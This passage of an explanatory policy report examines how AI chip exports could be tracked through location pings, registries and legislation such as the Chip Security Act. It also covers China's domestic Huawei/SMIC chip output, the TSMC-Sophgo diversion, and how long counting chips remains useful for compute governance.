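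This makes the method good at confirming that a chip is near a trusted server and much worse at finding one that has disappeared. A chip with no network connection doesn't reply. A missing reply is still a useful lead, because the ledger would show who had the chip last, but chips also go offline when they break or need repairs. If 1% of a million exported chips were offline for ordinary reasons, investigators would have 10,000 false leads to sort through.

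Location verification is also accurate only to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell apart two data centers in the same city. It can't always distinguish Malaysia from Singapore either, since Johor Bahru is less than 20 miles from central Singapore.

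The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to calculate how many diverted chips each method would detect and at what cost. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is strong evidence about relative cost if the team's assumptions are sound, but simulations can't show how real smugglers would respond. Feldgoise said that the checks would deter some smuggling, but that exactly how much is unknowable. He recommended inspections as a follow-up when a ping raises suspicion.

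Location checks work better with a chip registry, because a ping can confirm that a particular chip is in Malaysia, but someone still needs a list of the chips that should reply. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining delay-based checks with a central registry, and argues that a software-only version would be fairly cheap and feasible in the near future.

### The dispute over a mandate

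Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, the bill's original terms would require high-performance AI chips to have a security mechanism before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would also qualify, so a ping isn't required. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, and that an owner who knows when inspectors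 are coming can move things before they arrive. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the objection doesn't require any. Commerce could address it by requiring short-notice visits.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could track the chips, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

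Foster's account is secondhand and comes from a supporter of the bill, but it fits what Nvidia did next. On November 30, less than three weeks after the interview, the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products so that BIS can audit them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

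It is now hard to argue that location checks in general are infeasible, though the objection that they are untested is fairer. Voltgrid News reports that the tool covers 100,000 GPUs, which is less than 2% of the Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025, and that Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement. A tool that works with cooperative customers may also fail against an owner who tries to falsify the results. The requirement also doesn't cover distributors and resellers, who handle the chips before any neocloud does.

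Supply-chain concentration also makes chips easier to track after they leave the factory, because Nvidia dominates the market and could equip most chips with the same check. BIS would then have only one main system to evaluate. Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centers, where there are fewer resales to follow. But Nvidia would profit from the sales its check might flag, so BIS would need to test the system itself and see the raw results, including which chips failed to reply. Huang told the Senate that no company can stop smuggling alone and that Nvidia was committed to sharing information with the government.

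Congress was close to a mandate by early December. Interest in the chip bills had grown after reports of Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang testified that he had not believed she had such ties and had never given her confidential information. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed, and that Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

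As Faisal describes it, the Chip Security Act would let Commerce require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The choice matters because inventory tools were among the methods CSET judged insufficiently secure. The final text was not yet public on December 4, and the details could still change.

### Who is using the chip

A data center in Malaysia could pass every location check while a developer in China trains a model on its chips over the internet. In the opening statement, Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

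When a chip is used remotely, it stays in the declared country with the declared owner, so the ledger is correct and the chip has not been diverted. Epoch AI leaves remote use out of its smuggling estimates and notes that American export controls generally permit it, subject to restrictions on certain uses and screening against sanctions lists. The AI Overwatch Act, another of the bills Scott endorsed, includes language aimed at Chinese companies' remote access.

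Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues against location tracking in general, because a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company, or it could be part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The argument is right about use, but it doesn't undermine tracking as a check on smuggling, which only requires knowing whether the chip is still in Singapore.

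Under the know-your-customer rule that Sastry and colleagues suggest for cloud companies, a regulator would learn the name on the rental contract, but that name might belong to a subsidiary or a broker. The regulator would find it even harder to establish what the customer uses the chips for, because the same chips can train a new model one week and answer a chatbot's users the next without changing owner or location.

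## Chips made outside the tracked supply chain

A registry that starts from TSMC's packaging records would miss the AI chips that Chinese companies make for themselves, already more than a million a year. Whether the registry would still be useful depends on how good those chips are and whether outsiders can estimate their number.

### China's own supply chain

Huawei designs the Ascend series, China's leading AI chips, and SMIC is its main foundry. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it uses immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which sharpen the pattern by putting water between the lens and the wafer. To print finer lines than one exposure allows, SMIC exposes the same layer of the chip several times. This slows production, raises costs and adds chances for error.

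Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimeter, about half the density of the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei also made the processor dies smaller than in its previous chip, probably because a large die is more likely to contain a defect and SMIC's yields are worse than TSMC's.

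China's HBM comes from CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC. CXMT made so little at the start of 2026 that Huawei split the Ascend 950 into two versions. The 950DT uses the scarce HBM, while the 950PR uses slower memory and suits the part of running a model that involves more calculation than data movement.

SMIC still depends on foreign lithography machines, though that is starting to change. Aishengna, a state company in Shanghai, has begun producing immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted commercial-scale production for the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The forecast may still be right, since the five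 machines planned for 2026 need further testing and are too few to count as commercial-scale production.

Chinese EUV machines are further off. According to a Reuters report summarized by TrendForce (2025), Chinese engineers finished a prototype in early 2025 using parts from older ASML machines. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable machine within the next decade. These forecasts are closer than they seem, because a machine that can run day and night in a factory is much harder to build than a prototype that prints a few chips.

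### Output in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It reached this figure by adding up the memory Huawei could get:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
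| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Together these chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese firms produce, which would put the Chinese total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

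Huawei's projected output for 2026 is small next to Nvidia's, but on paper it would equal 44 clusters of 20,000 H100s, and a registry is supposed to notice even one cluster of that size. In practice, Huawei's chips fall further short of their rated speed than Nvidia's do, because Huawei's software is immature. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

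The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits output. About a third of the chips in the table need foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admits supply can't keep up with demand.

The figure for Chinese HBM is one of the least certain. At four stacks per chip, 240,000 chips would need nearly a million stacks from CXMT and XMC. But Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei hadn't named the source of the HBM it ships. Either Epoch AI's estimate is too high or some of that memory comes from elsewhere.

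Other forecasts don't all count the same thing, so their similar figures may not all support the total. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units in 2026. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* included an earlier projection of up to 1.6 million *dies*. Since the 910C and 950 each contain two processor dies, that would be enough for only about 800,000 chips.

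Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory. That would still be far less than Nvidia's output that year, but more than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026.

### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

Some of Huawei's chips use dies made inside the allied supply chain. American rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020, but Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC-made Ascend dies, according to The Decoder. Each 910C uses two dies, so that is enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs, nearly twice the number of Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025.

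The purchases came to light in October 2024, when the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC notified the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied having any business with Huawei. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions.

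BIS responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which requires foundries to presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip unless there is adequate evidence that it isn't. A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome this presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) announced the new rule as a measure against remote access, and it also requires a license for data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies.

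Under the rule, a foundry can no longer rely on the customer's own specifications to judge how powerful a chip is. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) says the rule also affects chips made on the decade-old 16 nm and 14 nm nodes, which go into phones, televisions and cars.

A chip registry would probably have recorded the Sophgo sales without flagging them. TSMC knew how many wafers it had made and whom it had billed, but not who was behind the customer. Counting finished packages would not have helped either, because TSMC sold wafers, and the processors were joined to Korean HBM elsewhere. Packaging is the best place to count most AI chips, but a registry also has to track AI dies that leave the foundry unpackaged.

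### Known factories and hidden ones

SMIC's factories would be outside an allied registry, but analysts know about them and can estimate their output from their equipment, the memory available to their customers and the chips that turn up for sale. A secret factory would be a bigger problem, because its output would be missing from both the registry and the estimates.

China has kept parts of its chip program secret for years. Staff on the EUV project worked in isolated teams, and buyers used middlemen to hide purchases of second-hand parts, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*. Aishengna has no website, and Reuters named it in a report almost three years after it was founded in August 2023. However, public records showed that it had seven billion yuan of registered capital, two state-owned shareholders and the same address as a lithography start-up.

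A factory making hundreds of thousands of chips is much harder to hide than a team building a few machines. The factory would need many kinds of equipment, a steady supply of pure chemicals and wafers, a large power connection and experienced engineers, whose former employers would notice them leaving. It would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). As long as HBM is scarce, a hidden factory would mostly take it from Huawei's known production, so it would add few AI chips to the total unless it used slower memory.

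Equipment sales are a useful but vague warning sign. Besi, a Dutch company, is the leading maker of machines that bond dies directly to one another. China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. That suggests advanced packaging is expanding in China, but not which factories have the machines or what they make with them. EV Group, which makes another important type of bonding machine, is privately owned and publishes no sales figures. A regulator would learn much more if toolmakers reported where they installed each machine.

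This sign will weaken as Chinese factories buy more Chinese equipment, because those sales won't appear in any foreign company's accounts. For the rest of this decade, though, undeclared production at a known site seems more likely than an entirely secret factory. Huawei is expanding its own plants, and SemiAnalysis thought in 2025 that they might match SMIC's capacity within a year.

### Whether controls wear out the chokepoints

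Critics of export controls argue that using a chokepoint weakens it. A Chinese company that can buy good foreign machines has little reason to risk buying a worse domestic one. If Washington blocks the foreign machines, the domestic supplier gains customers, money and practice, and its products improve. The foreign supplier loses sales that would have helped fund its next generation of machines. ASML has a lot to lose, since China provided about 16% of its net sales in the first half of 2026. Analysts cited in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) thought ASML's dominance was safe from Chinese competition unless the United States intervened.

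Khan (2021) argued the opposite in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*. China was already spending $15 billion a year on chip subsidies, so Khan thought it would try to replace foreign chips whether or not it faced new controls. But its factories depended on foreign machines, materials and software. By withholding these, the United States and its allies could keep China dependent on imported chips, which would give them influence over how China used the chips.

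Khan's brief recommends selling the chips themselves to China for most peaceful commercial uses, while monitoring exports and blocking buyers such as the military. This would have helped a registry by keeping Chinese buyers in the allied companies' records. The United States has since restricted many of the best AI chips as well as chipmaking machines, and buyers who switch from Nvidia to Huawei as a result disappear from those records.

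The evidence so far favors Khan on timing. In 2021 Khan put China's small production of 14 nm chips six years behind the state of the art. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) put Huawei and SMIC about five years behind TSMC. These are rough comparisons of manufacturing technology, but they don't suggest that China is catching up quickly. The gap between the chips themselves is growing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that the best American chips will go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's to seventeen times by 2027. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

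The critics have a better case on the direction of Chinese investment. Khan noted that only 8% of China's early subsidies went to equipment and materials, where the chokepoints were. Now a state company is building DUV machines, and SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Huawei also plans to get around its lack of EUV by stacking processor dies, using bonding machines that export controls mostly don't cover. The first Ascend chip made this way is due in 2030.

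Nobody knows how much of this China would have done without export controls. The controls have probably delayed China's chips and made it more determined to do without foreign suppliers, and the delay matters more in the short run. A registry might provoke less substitution than a ban if registered buyers could still get chips. But Chinese companies would have to believe that the US government wouldn't later use the same records to decide whom to cut off.

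### Whether China would join

China has good reasons to stay out of a registry run by its rivals. Joining would require it to disclose SMIC's output and CXMT's HBM production, which American analysts now have to guess. If American officials learned from these figures that one imported chemical or machine was limiting production, they would know what to restrict next.

Access to better chips is the obvious incentive for countries to enforce agreed rules. In a 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim suggested that chips could go only to countries that do so. This incentive weakens as China buys more of its own chips. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, describes Beijing's push for self-reliance. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's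 domestic market* expect foreign suppliers to meet about a tenth of Chinese demand.

China might be more interested in a reciprocal arrangement that let it inspect American data centers. The United States has far more AI chips, so China would learn a lot. Heim mentioned a more ambitious possibility, a "compute bank" of data centers under an international agency, modeled on proposals for a nuclear fuel bank. Neither seems likely while the two governments are trying to outbuild each other. An allied registry would have to estimate Chinese production, with a wide margin of error.

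### New firms in the allied chain

New foundries would be fairly easy to add to the registry. If Samsung or Intel wins more AI orders, as Samsung has with Tesla, the registry would need records from one more large company in an allied country. New chip designers don't add a place where chips must be counted, as long as they use the same foundries. But someone has to check who really owns each new designer, and that check can fail, as it did with Sophgo.

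Chips are more likely to go untracked when additional packaging companies are involved. If one company makes the dies and another packages them abroad, the registry has to match two sets of records and allow for scrap in both. BIS had offered a fast track for chips that went through approved packaging companies. According to 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, the November rule sharply cut it back to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms now face more checks because of other companies' evasion.

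AI chips without HBM are another gap, because auditors couldn't check their number against the memory makers' shipments. The Ascend 950PR is one example. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which has similar speed and memory bandwidth, uses graphics memory instead of HBM. If the HBM shortage leads more designers to avoid HBM, the cross-check will cover a smaller share of AI computing power.

### How long counting chips stays useful

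Even a complete registry would become less useful if developers needed fewer chips to reach a given capability. In the interview, Heim imagined a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips. Suppose training a certain dangerous model takes 20,000 chips today, and better algorithms and faster chips halve that number every year. After two years, a developer could train the model with 5,000 chips, without exceeding the threshold, and after ten years with about 20.

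According to the podcast's summary, compute governance has "a decade or two" before home computers can do what once needed a supercomputer. Heim did not use that phrase or give a firm date, but said that controlling compute gains some more years.

Heim was somewhat optimistic because the largest developers' use of compute was then doubling every six months, faster than the compute needed for a fixed capability was falling. The most advanced models would therefore still need huge numbers of chips, and a registry could still show who was able to train them, even after older capabilities had spread. Heim hoped that the biggest companies and governments could use their better models to defend against misuse of the weaker ones, but wasn't sure this would work.
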